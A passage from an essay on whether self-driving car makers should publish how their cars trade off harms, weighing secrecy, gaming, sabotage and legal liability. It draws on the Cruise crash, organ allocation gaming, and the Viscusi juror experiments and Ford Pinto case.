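Cholbi grants that such testimony can be self-serving, so it is a starting point for inquiry that others can challenge. The argument also does not show that developers need to publish their rules, because a company could interview several hundred cyclists under a confidentiality agreement and learn most of what they know. However, the company would choose whom to consult, and cyclists outside the group could not point out what it had missed.

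### Why societies hide tragic choices

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt gave a different explanation for secrecy in their 1978 book *Tragic Choices*. A society may believe that life is beyond price and still have to decide how many dialysis machines to buy and which patients get them. If it decided openly, it would have to admit that it puts a price on life. So societies often leave the decision to bodies that don't give reasons, such as juries, or switch to another method when people notice the harm the current one does. On this account, harm tradeoffs hidden in software have a social use, because they let people go on believing that every life has absolute priority.

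The history of dialysis also shows that hiding the choice can do harm. In the early 1960s, a Seattle committee made up mostly of laypeople chose which patients would get treatment, partly by their standing in the community. Many readers were appalled when *Life* magazine described its work in 1962. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it. Much else happened in those ten years, so the article can't be the whole explanation, but publicity drew attention to the shortage as well as to the committee. If a company published how its cars divide a narrow road between a cyclist and a lorry, the city might decide to lower the speed limit or build a cycle lane, which would leave the cars much less risk to divide. Calabresi and Bobbitt treat honesty as one of the values at stake, so they do not simply recommend concealment.

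The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen suggested in 1984 that it can be useful for the public and officials to hear different rules. He distinguished conduct rules, which guide the public's behavior, from decision rules, which officials use to judge it. He imagined a world in which each group hears only its own rules. The public would hear that threats are no excuse for committing a crime, while judges would hear that they should excuse someone whom a threat had overwhelmed. People would then try hard to resist threats, and the courts could still be merciful. A car company might likewise argue that pedestrians need only the conduct rule "don't step out in front of a car", and that the planner's weights are decision rules.

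The comparison fails because Dan-Cohen's judges hide leniency, which leaves the defendant better off than the public rule would suggest, while a company that hides the low weight it gives cyclists is hiding a risk from the people who bear it. The distinction applies better to details that would change how people behave around the car, such as how readily it brakes for someone who cuts in.

### What counts as a term

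A company could say that its harm-tradeoff rules are like the software a bank uses to detect fraud. A borrower should know the interest rate on a loan but has no claim to see that software. Similarly, a cyclist cares about the chance of being hit, and a reliable figure for that would be more useful than a list of the weights a car gives to different harms.

This has some merit, but such a figure could take decades to establish, and it wouldn't explain why the cyclist bears the risk. Imagine two companies whose fleets hit cyclists equally often, one because of its sensors' limits and the other because the company accepts extra danger to cyclists to save its passengers ten seconds. Cyclists have a complaint against the second company that they don't have against the first.

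The terms therefore include how much of one person's safety the car gives up for another's safety, for time or for property. The nearest equivalent for a car that learned its ordering is a set of flip-test results.

### What people can do with the knowledge

Passengers who dislike a company's rule can take another taxi, but pedestrians can't avoid the company's cars except by staying at home. Knowing the rule may leave pedestrians worse off if it only worries them. So publication helps people outside the car only if they can object and someone, such as a regulator or a city council with a say over permits, has to respond.

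Human drivers can get a licence without declaring how much room they leave for bicycles or whether they would swerve to save a dog. It can seem unfair to require such disclosures from software that may well drive better than they do.

Most human drivers couldn't say how they trade off harms, whereas a company can look up its weights or run tests. The larger difference is that one setting governs a whole fleet. A cyclist who complains about a driver can at best change how that driver behaves, but a company that changes its setting changes how all its cars pass cyclists. Traffic law, including speed limits and minimum passing distances, is public, and it is the closest thing human drivers have to a fleet-wide setting.

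People can challenge a published ranking, as the disputes over triage plans in 2020 show. As American hospitals prepared for a shortage of ventilators that March, disability organisations read states' plans for rationing them. Alabama's 2010 plan described people with severe intellectual disabilities as poor candidates for a ventilator. The organisations complained to the civil rights office of the federal health department, and Alabama withdrew the criteria in early April. The same month, Pennsylvania removed criteria that automatically gave people with particular disabilities lower priority.

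The plans resembled harm-tradeoff rules because officials had ranked people before knowing who the patients would be. The ranking was public, so the organisations could challenge it without waiting for a hospital to turn someone away.

Publication alone was not enough, however. Alabama's criteria had been public for ten years before the complaint succeeded. By then the danger was close, and groups with lawyers had a reason to read them. Those groups could also rely on a law against disability discrimination and an agency with the power to enforce it. A cyclist who learns that a company's cars pass at 1.1 metres may have no law that requires a wider gap. Alabama's criteria also named the disability explicitly. If the state had instead ranked patients by a score from a program trained on hospital records, the result could have been just as discriminatory, but the groups would have had to run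 invented patients through the program to find out.

In 2016 a Mercedes manager suggested that the company's self-driving cars would save the people inside them first. Germany's 2022 decree on autonomous vehicles forbids this in a provision nicknamed the "Mercedes rule". The manager's offhand remark had given lawmakers something to correct before such cars were in general use.

### Would publication have exposed Cruise's flaw?

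The claim that nothing works as well as publication is the hardest to defend, and a crash in San Francisco is a useful test of it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the robotaxi company Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres underneath it. Engineers who examined the crash for Cruise found that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact and had failed to keep track of her.

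Deciding whether a car should pull over after a collision means trading off harms. Staying in the lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance, but moving may injure someone beside or beneath the car. San Francisco's fire department had complained that summer about driverless cars getting in its crews' way, so Cruise had good reason to want its cars out of the lane.

Publishing general principles would not have helped, because Cruise could have sincerely promised to put human life first. If it had published the more specific rule that its cars pull over after a minor side impact, a paramedic might have asked how the car checks that nobody is underneath. Most readers would probably have thought the rule sensible, even if that question seems obvious now. They also had no way of knowing that the software could mistake a frontal impact for a side impact.

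Tests with a dummy trapped under the car would have been much more likely to expose the flaw. But Cruise could publish only tests it had thought to run, and it would presumably have fixed the software if it had run this one. At most, publication could have let outsiders propose the test. An independent examiner with confidential access could have proposed it too, so the case supports outside scrutiny more clearly than it supports publication. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

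After the crash, Cruise employees played a video of it for regulators without pointing out that the car had dragged the woman, and the company later admitted submitting a false report to a federal investigation. California suspended its permits on 24 October. No rule published beforehand would have prevented this, and the remedy is a strict duty to report crashes fully. But the episode weakens the case for relying on companies' own descriptions of their rules, because a company that leaves the worst part out of a crash report could also omit the worst parts of its rules when describing them publicly.

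### Rules written by the state

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the state should make these choices, rather than companies in private. Kirchmair's legal argument starts from the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to take reasonable precautions against deadly risks they know about. Programmers, unlike human drivers, can decide in advance how an unavoidable crash will go. Kirchmair holds that a private company has no authority to decide which strangers die, and that a legislature that doesn't decide leaves the choice to the company. Letting the car carry on or choose at random also needs a justification, because it would let more people die than a rule that protects the larger group.

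It doesn't follow that every such choice belongs in a statute. Manufacturers already decide things that affect who dies, such as the shape of a bonnet, and regulators usually set limits without designing the car. *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, by the EU experts' rapporteur Santoni de Sio (2021), notes the experts' view that legislation alone may be insufficient and that manufacturers and users have to take part. But Kirchmair's argument makes it harder for companies to justify making these choices themselves and keeping them secret. If they exercise something close to public authority, people can expect public reasons for how they use it.

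In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made a related argument, based on self-interest, for one mandatory setting. They said that if people could choose how their own cars behave, they would end up in a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented figures for one person's yearly risk of death, per million.

| | Other cars minimise total harm | Other cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
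| Your car minimises total harm | 10 | 16 |
| Your car protects you | 8 | 14 |

You lower your risk by 2 if you set your car to protect you, whatever other people choose. Everyone therefore chooses that setting and faces a risk of 14, when a mandatory setting would give them all a risk of 10. Companies competing for passengers face much the same incentive.

The argument assumes that people face similar risks. Someone who only cycles has no car setting to give up and would gain from the mandatory one, whereas someone who always travels in a heavy car might be safer if everybody chose a selfish setting. A legislature would still need some other basis for deciding between their interests.

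Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, objects that Paulo and Kirchmair's book pays too little attention to engineering. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral researcher. The article also questions a figure that matters for their proposal to protect the larger group. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of people in one study still wanted to save as many lives as possible when they could choose equal treatment instead. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the numbers appear to be reversed, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and 17.9% choosing to save more lives. If so, public support for a rule that counts victims is much weaker than the book suggests.

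Hölzer would make braking the default in a crash, because swerving adds risks that the car can't estimate well. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, already comes close to this. It allows a car to swerve only if three conditions hold:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking, for the people in the car and for other road users.
- The car will not hit another vehicle or road user on its new path.
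- No vehicle in the other lane has to brake unmanageably hard.

The regulation was written mainly for motorways, but it can also be applied to the earlier example of the fallen cyclist, where braking was much more likely to injure somebody than swerving into parked vehicles. Read literally, the second condition forbids hitting the parked vehicles, so the car would have to brake despite the higher risk of injury. The rule is easy to understand and test, but in this case it conflicts with putting people before property.

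Laws are public, so a state-written rule would publish the principle and probably the ordering. Developers would still have a good deal to disclose, because they decide when the emergency rule takes over, how the car drives until then, and how to estimate whether swerving is "at least as safe". That estimate requires comparing a likely broken leg with an unlikely death.

Hölzer points out that sensors have more trouble detecting small objects, so children may get less protection even from a rule that treats everyone equally, and that policymakers must decide how much of this inequality to accept. They can't decide that unless companies give them separate detection figures for children and adults.

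Paulo and Kirchmair say that "regulation needs to talk to code", and a law could even set the numbers, such as equal weights for cyclists and passengers and a gap of at least 1.5 metres between cars and cyclists. Cars with the same legal weights could still estimate risks differently, so developers would also have to publish test results. A cycling group could then compare the measured gaps with the legal minimum and report any shortfall to the authority that approved the fleet.

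## Would published rules be gamed?

The published figures that help a cycling group check a company's passing distances could also help an impatient driver work out how late they can cut in front of its cars. The objection from gaming has three premises:

1. Someone gains by exploiting the rule.
2. That person can change what the system responds to.
3. Publication teaches them something that they would not learn by watching the machines.

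The first two are often true of cars. The third is harder to establish, because people who might want to exploit self-driving cars can watch them make decisions on public streets.

### When secrecy helps

Banks, insurers, police forces and tax authorities cite the threat of gaming to justify keeping their algorithms secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that the threat is real in far fewer cases than these organisations suggest.

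Gaming depends on proxies, which are stand-ins for something the decision maker can't observe. The police can't see who is smuggling drugs, so an algorithm might flag people who buy a plane ticket with cash at the last minute. A smuggler who learns this can book two weeks ahead with a credit card. According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure causes harmful gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The proxy is loosely connected to what the decision maker wants to know.
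- People can change the features that the disclosure reveals.
- Changing them is worth the cost.
- The change gets people a better result without making them deserve one.

The smuggler meets the last condition. A loan applicant who starts paying bills on time after reading that lenders reward prompt payment doesn't meet it, because the applicant has really become a safer borrower. Similarly, cyclists wouldn't be gaming anything if more of them bought lights after a company disclosed that its cars detect cyclists from further away when they have lights.

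The case for secrecy is strongest when the people who might exploit the rules are capable and determined. Cofone and Strandburg quote the legal scholar William Stuntz, who thought it crazy to debate counterterrorism tactics in public because the most dangerous terrorists will use whatever they learn. Secrecy also helps where enforcement is patchy. For example, drunk drivers who know where the checkpoints are can take another road.

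For less extreme cases, Cofone and Strandburg suggest disclosing which features count but not their weights, as banks do with credit scores. Applicants then can't easily tell which changes would raise their scores. This compromise works less well for cars, because cyclists need the weights or test results to check a company's promises.

Secrecy also hides less about a car's rules than about a lender's. A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi sees within seconds whether it brakes and can try again at the next junction, whereas a loan applicant gets one answer and rarely sees anyone else's. The driver is unintentionally running a rough version of the flip tests that a regulator might use.

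Cofone and Strandburg add that decision makers have an interest in exaggerating the threat of gaming, since it gives them an excuse to hide a bad rule. They could often improve the rule instead.

### Taking advantage of a cautious car

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats crossing the road as a game of chicken. Each side wants the other to give way, but a collision is the worst result for both. The table illustrates this with invented payoffs.

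| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian 10, car 0 | Both −100,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Both 0 | Pedestrian 0, car 10 |

The pedestrian's best choice depends on the chance, *p*, that the car keeps going. Waiting is worth nothing, and stepping out is worth on average

10 × (1 − p) − 100,000 × p

Stepping out has a positive average payoff only if *p*, the chance that the car fails to stop, is below about 1 in 10,000. If human drivers fail to stop one time in 1,000, stepping out averages about −90 points, so the pedestrian waits. If self-driving cars fail one time in a million, stepping out averages 9.9 points, so the pedestrian crosses.

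Millard-Ball's model gives the same pattern. The pedestrian yields to a human driver but crosses in front of a self-driving car. This is because, as UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* reports, the pedestrian knows the car won't be drunk or distracted and will follow the law. The pedestrian doesn't need to know any of the planner's weights, only that the car will almost certainly stop, which anyone can learn from the company's advertising or by watching a crossing for an afternoon.

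Some of this behaviour is welcome. A pedestrian who steps onto a marked crossing is often using a right of way that human drivers ignore. UC Santa Cruz reports that Millard-Ball expects cautious cars to encourage neighbourhoods built around walking, but also that yielding to pedestrians so often may slow the cars down and put people off using them. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a blog post about the research, describes an imagined 2050 in which Manhattan and San Francisco are gridlocked.

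Experiments suggest that people treat cooperative machines worse than cooperative people. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played simple games for money with either an anonymous human or an AI agent. The agent cooperated about as often as human players had.

In one of the games, chicken, two players who both cooperated got 70 points each. A player who pushed ahead while the other cooperated got 100 and left the other with 20. If both pushed ahead, both got nothing. Among 204 players, 69% cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI. They expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from the human, so distrust of the AI does not explain the difference.

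The gap was much larger in a trust game with 403 players. The first player could end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second, who could give both players 70 or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The share of second players who chose the fair split was 75% when the first player was human and 34% when it was an AI. In another game, people who had exploited a kind AI felt less guilty than people who had exploited a kind human.

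In a game where taking advantage of a cooperative partner brought no extra money, people cooperated at similar rates with humans (86%) and machines (80%). This suggests that when people exploit machines, they do it for the gain and not simply to beat the machine.

The result from the game of chicken, which is closest to the crossing game, is less secure than the one from the trust game. When Karpus and colleagues repeated chicken with different descriptions of the AI, more people cooperated with it, perhaps partly because the pandemic had made them more cautious. Cooperation in the trust game stayed low. In most of the experiments, however, the AI's points benefited nobody, whereas someone who pushes in front of an occupied robotaxi delays its passengers.

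The experiments also don't test publication directly. Karpus and colleagues varied how they described the AI, and told some players nothing about how it reasoned, but they did not compare players who knew its exact rule with players who didn't. The second players in the trust game saw that the AI had cooperated, much as a driver sees a robotaxi slow down. Karpus and colleagues warn that people may exploit AI more readily if industry and legislators publicise that it is benevolent by default, which is a reason to be as careful with slogans as with technical disclosure. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, says that self-driving cars will cause jams of their own if nobody lets them join the traffic.

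People's behavior also seems to depend on where they live. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier study. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, which they illustrate with two cars approaching each other on a road narrowed by a broken-down truck. Both can get through if both slow down, but a driver who expects the other to slow down can keep going without slowing.

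| Share who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Japanese players who exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did, 2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. The 10-point gap in the Japanese trust game was too small to rule out chance, but a larger study might find some exploitation there too. Even so, the same disclosure could cause more trouble in Phoenix than in Tokyo.

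Companies can respond to gaming by changing how their cars drive. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Waymo had deliberately made its robotaxis drive more assertively. Other drivers gain less by cutting in front of a more assertive car, whether or not its rules are public. Companies have less freedom to do this with pedestrians. "The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians" in *Maclean's* points out that a manufacturer that accepts liability for collisions has to design its cars to avoid any contact with pedestrians.

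The same reasoning applies to robots that stop whenever somebody comes close. A warehouse worker who wants to delay one will learn how after one attempt, whether or not the manufacturer publishes the rule.

### The cyclist with a helmet

Suppose a car cannot avoid hitting one of two cyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A planner that minimises expected injury will steer towards the cyclist with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. This rule is awkward because it puts people at greater risk for taking a precaution. The philosopher Patrick Lin and the engineer Noah Goodall both discussed a version of this case with motorcyclists.

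In an invented example, a collision kills 10% of cyclists with helmets and 15% of those without, and the car picks at random if the two cyclists are equally protected. Your chance of dying in the dilemma is then:

| | The other cyclist wears a helmet | The other cyclist doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| You wear a helmet | 5% | 10% |
| You don't | 0% | 7.5% |

Whatever the other cyclist does, you are safer in this situation without a helmet. If both of you reason this way, you each face a 7.5% risk when you could have faced 5%.

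If the company kept the rule secret so that people went on wearing helmets, the car would still steer towards the cyclist with the helmet. That cyclist would bear the extra risk without being able to find out about it, object to it or avoid it. Cyclists who took off their helmets to defeat the rule would have good moral grounds for doing so, and under David Luban's version of the publicity test, that counts against the rule itself.

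A better response is to make the planner ignore helmets. In the example, this raises the average risk of death from 10% to 12.5% when only one cyclist has a helmet, because the car no longer picks the better-protected one. A company could publicly defend the higher risk as necessary to avoid penalising people who protect themselves. It may have to decide this itself, since it is unclear whether a legal ban on weighting people by personal characteristics covers what they wear.

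The effect on helmet use would probably be small. Dilemmas are rare, and a helmet still helps in falls and in collisions with human drivers. The effect would matter more if the planner also used helmets to estimate harm in everyday driving, because the car might then pass helmeted cyclists more closely every time. Testers could check for this by repeating the same overtakes past a dummy with and without a helmet.

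### Deliberate sabotage

Some people may want to cause a crash or stop a whole fleet. They are more like Stuntz's terrorists than like loan applicants, because they may be willing to spend months studying a system for one attack. Precise technical information, such as source code or the conditions in which a car fails to detect something, would help them most. Knowing that a company ranks people above property or gives cyclists and passengers equal weight would help them very little.

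The third premise is sometimes true here. Rare failures seldom show up in ordinary traffic, so finding them by observation takes a long time, and an attacker who experiments on the street risks arrest. A document listing known weaknesses would spare attackers that time and risk.

Researchers who find a security flaw in software usually report it to the developer privately and publish it after the developer has had time to fix it. Developers of self-driving cars could likewise delay publishing a test result that reveals an unfixed weakness, provided that they tell the regulator at once and publish by a set deadline. Without a deadline, a company could label any embarrassing result a security matter and never release it.

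Keeping software secret protects against only some attacks. Protesters in Los Angeles destroyed several Waymo cars in June 2025 without needing to know how the cars rank harms.

### A published priority list for hearts

The US rules for allocating donor hearts are a good example of a public ranking that people had strong reasons to exploit. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network publishes the criteria that determine which patients come first. Until 2018 there were three tiers, and the top one included people in very different degrees of danger. James and Smith (2024), in *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, report that waiting-list death rates ranged from 4.8% to 35.7% across groups within that tier.

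In October 2018 the OPTN moved to six tiers, and a patient's tier depended heavily on their treatment. Patients with a balloon pump, a device that inflates and deflates in the aorta to help the heart, could enter the second-highest tier. Patients on high doses of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat could enter the third.

A patient's treatment is a loose proxy for how urgently they need a heart, because doctors choose the treatment. Carmack (2023), in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a briefing for the OPTN's board, reports that people warned in 2016 that the new tiers would encourage hospitals to use balloon pumps to move patients up the list. The OPTN tightened the criteria in response but kept the pumps in the second tier, because patients with them died about as often at the time as others in that tier.

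The share of patients who had a balloon pump at the time of their transplant rose from 13% before the change to nearly 40% after it. One analysis that James and Smith review found a similar rise, from 7% to 25%. Another found that the share with long-term implanted pumps fell from 42% to 21%. The new rules had moved those patients down the list.

Part of this would have happened even if no doctor had changed a treatment. The new rules moved patients with balloon pumps up the list, so more of the people receiving hearts would have had one. But in *The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy*, Chung, Anderson and colleagues (2020) also found more balloon pumps than expected, and fewer patients on drugs, among patients joining the list. A small comparison between hospitals also suggests that doctors changed treatments in response to the rules. Among patients in shock because their hearts were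 failing, the share on temporary mechanical support rose from 25% to 43% at American transplant centres in the year after the change. It stayed at 24% in other cardiac intensive care units, where a general shift in medical opinion should also have raised it.

There are innocent explanations too. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that its high-priority patients were sicker at the outset after 2018 than before. Waits also became shorter, which makes a temporary pump more practical. In one study, patients with balloon pumps spent 15 days on the list after the change, down from 35. The study also found little change in these patients' medical characteristics, which James and Smith take as reassurance about gaming.

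Other evidence is less reassuring. Carmack reports that death rates on the waiting list among patients with balloon pumps came to resemble those in the third tier. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* looked at people with certain rarer heart conditions, who generally benefit little from such devices. They too seem to have reached the second tier through balloon pumps, rather than through the exceptions the OPTN had created for them. So some doctors probably chose pumps partly to raise their patients' priority, but we can't tell from these studies how many. Each of those doctors may have been doing their best for their own patient, even though every patient who moved up the list pushed others down.

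The OPTN considered moving balloon pumps down a tier, but that would have hurt patients for whom a pump really was the best treatment. In December 2023 its board instead approved a rule that hospitals must normally try drugs first and show that they failed. The rule makes exceptions for emergencies. It also covers similar devices that are easy to insert, so that hospitals can't simply switch to another pump. Depending on which records the OPTN used, between 65% and 83% of the 2,206 earlier balloon pump listings would not have met the new requirement. (Some of those patients might have qualified if their doctors had known that they needed to try drugs first.)

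Hospitals can also ask for an exception to the criteria. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* found that about a fifth of the 38,594 adults who joined the list between October 2018 and the end of 2023 had at least one such request, and reviewers approved every request for 93% of those patients. A stricter published rule may therefore lead hospitals to request exceptions for more patients.

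All three premises of the gaming objection hold for heart transplants. The gain may be a patient's life, doctors control the treatment, and nobody could work out the exact criteria by watching transplants. By contrast, a driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi gains a few seconds and can learn how by trying it. The OPTN chose to improve its proxy rather than hide the criteria. Because it had published the rules for comment, it had heard about the weakness two years before they took effect, but it didn't approve a remedy until five years after the change. A car company could change a threshold much faster with a software update.

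### What each level of disclosure gives away

How much publication helps someone to game the system depends on the level of detail and on how often they already see the machines.

| What the company publishes | What people can learn by watching | What publication adds, and for whom |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | That the cars are cautious around people | Almost nothing for anyone who wants to exploit them |
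| The ordering | Very little about crashes, which are rare | Cyclists and regulators learn which harms come first; other drivers could seldom exploit this without risking a crash themselves |
| Numbers for everyday driving | Typical passing distances and how readily the cars give way | A shortcut for drivers who rarely meet the fleet; little for daily commuters |
| Numbers for emergencies | Almost nothing | Some help to a saboteur, little to an impatient driver |
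| Test results | Ordinary behaviour, but few rare failures | Reliable comparisons for cyclists; help for a saboteur if they reveal an unfixed weakness |
| Code | Almost nothing about how it works | Most help to a skilled attacker |

The case for withholding code is therefore much stronger than the case for withholding the ordering, even before considering trade secrets. Some of the everyday numbers are easier to exploit than others. Other road users can do little harm with the passing distance that cyclists want to know. An impatient driver could make more use of the gap at which the car brakes for someone cutting in. A company could publish the passing distance exactly and give only a range for the braking gap. Regular commuters would soon learn the braking gap anyway, so the range would mostly keep it from people who rarely drive near the cars.

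## Would publication increase legal liability?

Lawyers could use a published harm-tradeoff rule as evidence against the company that wrote it. If a car injures a cyclist and its maker's website lists the cost of a serious injury as 500,000 euros, the cyclist's lawyer can read that figure to a jury. According to the liability objection, the published rule proves that the company foresaw this kind of injury, put a price on it and went ahead anyway.

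The objection holds only if a published rule hurts the developer's defense more than the same rule would if the victim's lawyers obtained it during the case.

### How a crash victim would use the rule

In the United States, both buyers and bystanders injured by a product can sue on the grounds that its design was defective. Courts use two main tests, depending on the state. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and the victim usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury.

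A published rule helps a plaintiff most under the risk-utility test. In the earlier example of the fallen cyclist, raising the price of an injury from 500,000 to 2 million euros makes the car swerve instead of brake. The cyclist's lawyer can therefore propose an alternative design that changes only that number and costs nothing to install, whereas most alternative designs need new parts.

The company can answer that the number applies to every situation its cars meet. A higher number makes them swerve more often, which damages property and sometimes injures the people inside. If a lawyer proposes a setting that would prevent some collisions with cyclists but cause as many with oncoming vehicles, it would change who is hit without making the design safer. The company's position is much weaker if its rule allowed cars to endanger cyclists to save passengers ten seconds.

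Even a good answer may not persuade jurors. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook on a passenger who was hurt when somebody pressed an escalator's stop button. The jury could see the injured passenger, but not the people who would be hurt if the button were harder to find. Similarly, jurors can't see the people a car avoided hitting.

In Germany, the victim may not need the rule to get compensation. Diestel's doctoral thesis on liability for autonomous vehicle crashes, *Die Haftung für Unfälle mit autonomen Fahrzeugen*, explains that a car's keeper is liable for the harm the car causes even if nobody was at fault. Keepers must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Diestel finds that this system still works when the car has no driver.

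A victim who sues the manufacturer has to show that the car was less safe than people could objectively expect. Diestel suggests comparing the car's behaviour in the crash with that of competing autonomous cars and of an average human driver. Diestel considers it a design defect if a car makes an objectively wrong decision in a dilemma because its program for such cases is missing or inadequate, so a manufacturer can't escape liability by having no rule.

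### What mock jurors punished

The best evidence for the objection comes from experiments by the economist W. Kip Viscusi. *Corporate risk analysis*, published in 2000, describes the first, which involved 489 people eligible for jury service in the United States. Each read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system. The change would have cost 400 dollars per vehicle and 40 million dollars in total, or 4 million per life saved. The company didn't make the change, and a court had already awarded a victim's family 800,000 dollars in compensation. The participants read standard jury instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, which punish the company and deter others.

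Different groups read different accounts of how the company had decided. The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up with 206 people.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis that valued a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis that valued a life at $3 million, the road safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
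| An analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| An analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The company was right by the regulator's standard not to spend 4 million dollars per life saved, but jurors punished it most when it had used that standard. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to award more.

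These people read a short summary alone, whereas a jury hears both sides and deliberates. But real verdicts have gone the same way. In 1997 a jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million in punitive damages after a boy was thrown from a minivan whose rear door had opened. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch that would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling.

The experiments are weaker evidence about publication, because they compared companies that had analysed a risk with companies that hadn't, rather than published analyses with secret ones. They give a company more reason to avoid analysing a risk than to keep an existing analysis secret. A carmaker can build cars without writing memos about fuel tanks, but a planner that compares weighted costs can't run without the weights.

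A company whose cars learned their priorities can avoid having a number for how they trade a cyclist's safety for time by not running the flip tests that would reveal it. If fear of juries led companies to skip these tests, the result would be worse than secrecy, because even the engineers wouldn't know how their cars make that trade.

The explained analysis is the closest to what a careful company would publish. Fewer people wanted to punish the company with the explained analysis than the one with no analysis, but with roughly 100 people per scenario, the difference could be due to chance. It is reasonable to conclude that an explanation can remove the extra penalty, but not that it makes a company safer in court than doing no analysis would.

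All the scenarios also set lives against money. Jurors might be more tolerant of a rule that divides risk between a cyclist and a lorry driver, since the company doesn't profit from either person's injury. They would probably be less tolerant of the weights for delay and property damage.

It also matters whether a judge or a jury decides the case. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* compared the first group of mock jurors with a sample of American state judges. The judges made fewer errors about risk and were less inclined to expect zero risk. In Germany, judges decide product liability cases without a jury and punitive damages are not available, so the experiments are a poor guide to outcomes there.

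### The Ford Pinto memo

The Ford Pinto case makes corporate lawyers more nervous about written tradeoffs than any other. In 1972 a Pinto, a small car, stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, as the appeal judge Tamura recounted in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). The trial judge later cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

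"The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case", a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrects the popular story that a Ford memo calculated it would be cheaper to compensate people who burned to death in Pintos than to make an 11-dollar repair. According to the summary in Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’*, the memo was about American cars in general, dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and didn't consider what Ford might have to pay in court.

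The memo's figures fit Schwartz's account. Ford put the cost of the change at $137.5 million. At $11 per vehicle, that covers 12.5 million vehicles, several times the number of Pintos it ever built. Ford had prepared the analysis because the road safety regulator was planning a new rule. The company estimated the benefits at $49.6 million and valued each death from burns at $200,000, a figure Viscusi considers far too low.

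The correction doesn't clear the Pinto, because the jury heard other evidence, including crash tests in which the fuel system had failed. But the myth has lasted. The psychologist Robert MacCoun replied to Viscusi's first experiment in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*. He called the result unsurprising after the outcry over Ford's decision, and he repeated the popular version of that decision, in which a cost-benefit analysis led Ford to reject an 11-dollar change to each Pinto.

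The memo also hurt Ford without Ford publicising it. A magazine article made it famous in 1977, and by then other people were explaining what it meant. If Ford had published the analysis and clearly explained its purpose, critics would still have attacked the 200,000 dollar value it placed on a life, but they would have found it harder to present the memo as a plan to let Pinto drivers burn.

Indiana prosecutors also charged Ford with reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a burning Pinto in 1978. The law professor Richard Epstein writes that publicity was so hostile that Ford had the trial moved some fifty miles, to a town where it hoped for a fairer jury. The jury acquitted the company in 1980.

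### Publishing compared with being caught

American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other before trial, so a company can't count on keeping its rule secret. In a 1973 memo, the General Motors engineer Edward Ivey estimated that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, though he added that a human life was beyond value. The memo came out in litigation and contributed to a $101 million punitive award in one case. In another case, in 1999, the victims' lawyers argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car, and the jury awarded $4.8 billion.

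Ivey had used 200,000 dollars per death, the same figure as Ford. Viscusi recalculated the benefit of moving the tank using 7 million dollars per death and 55 deaths a year, spread over 5 million cars:

55 × 7,000,000 / 5,000,000 = 77 dollars per car

That is about nine times the cost of moving the tank. If GM had published Ivey's calculation in 1973, an economist could have objected to the value it used for a life decades before the jury did, though we can't know whether GM would have listened.

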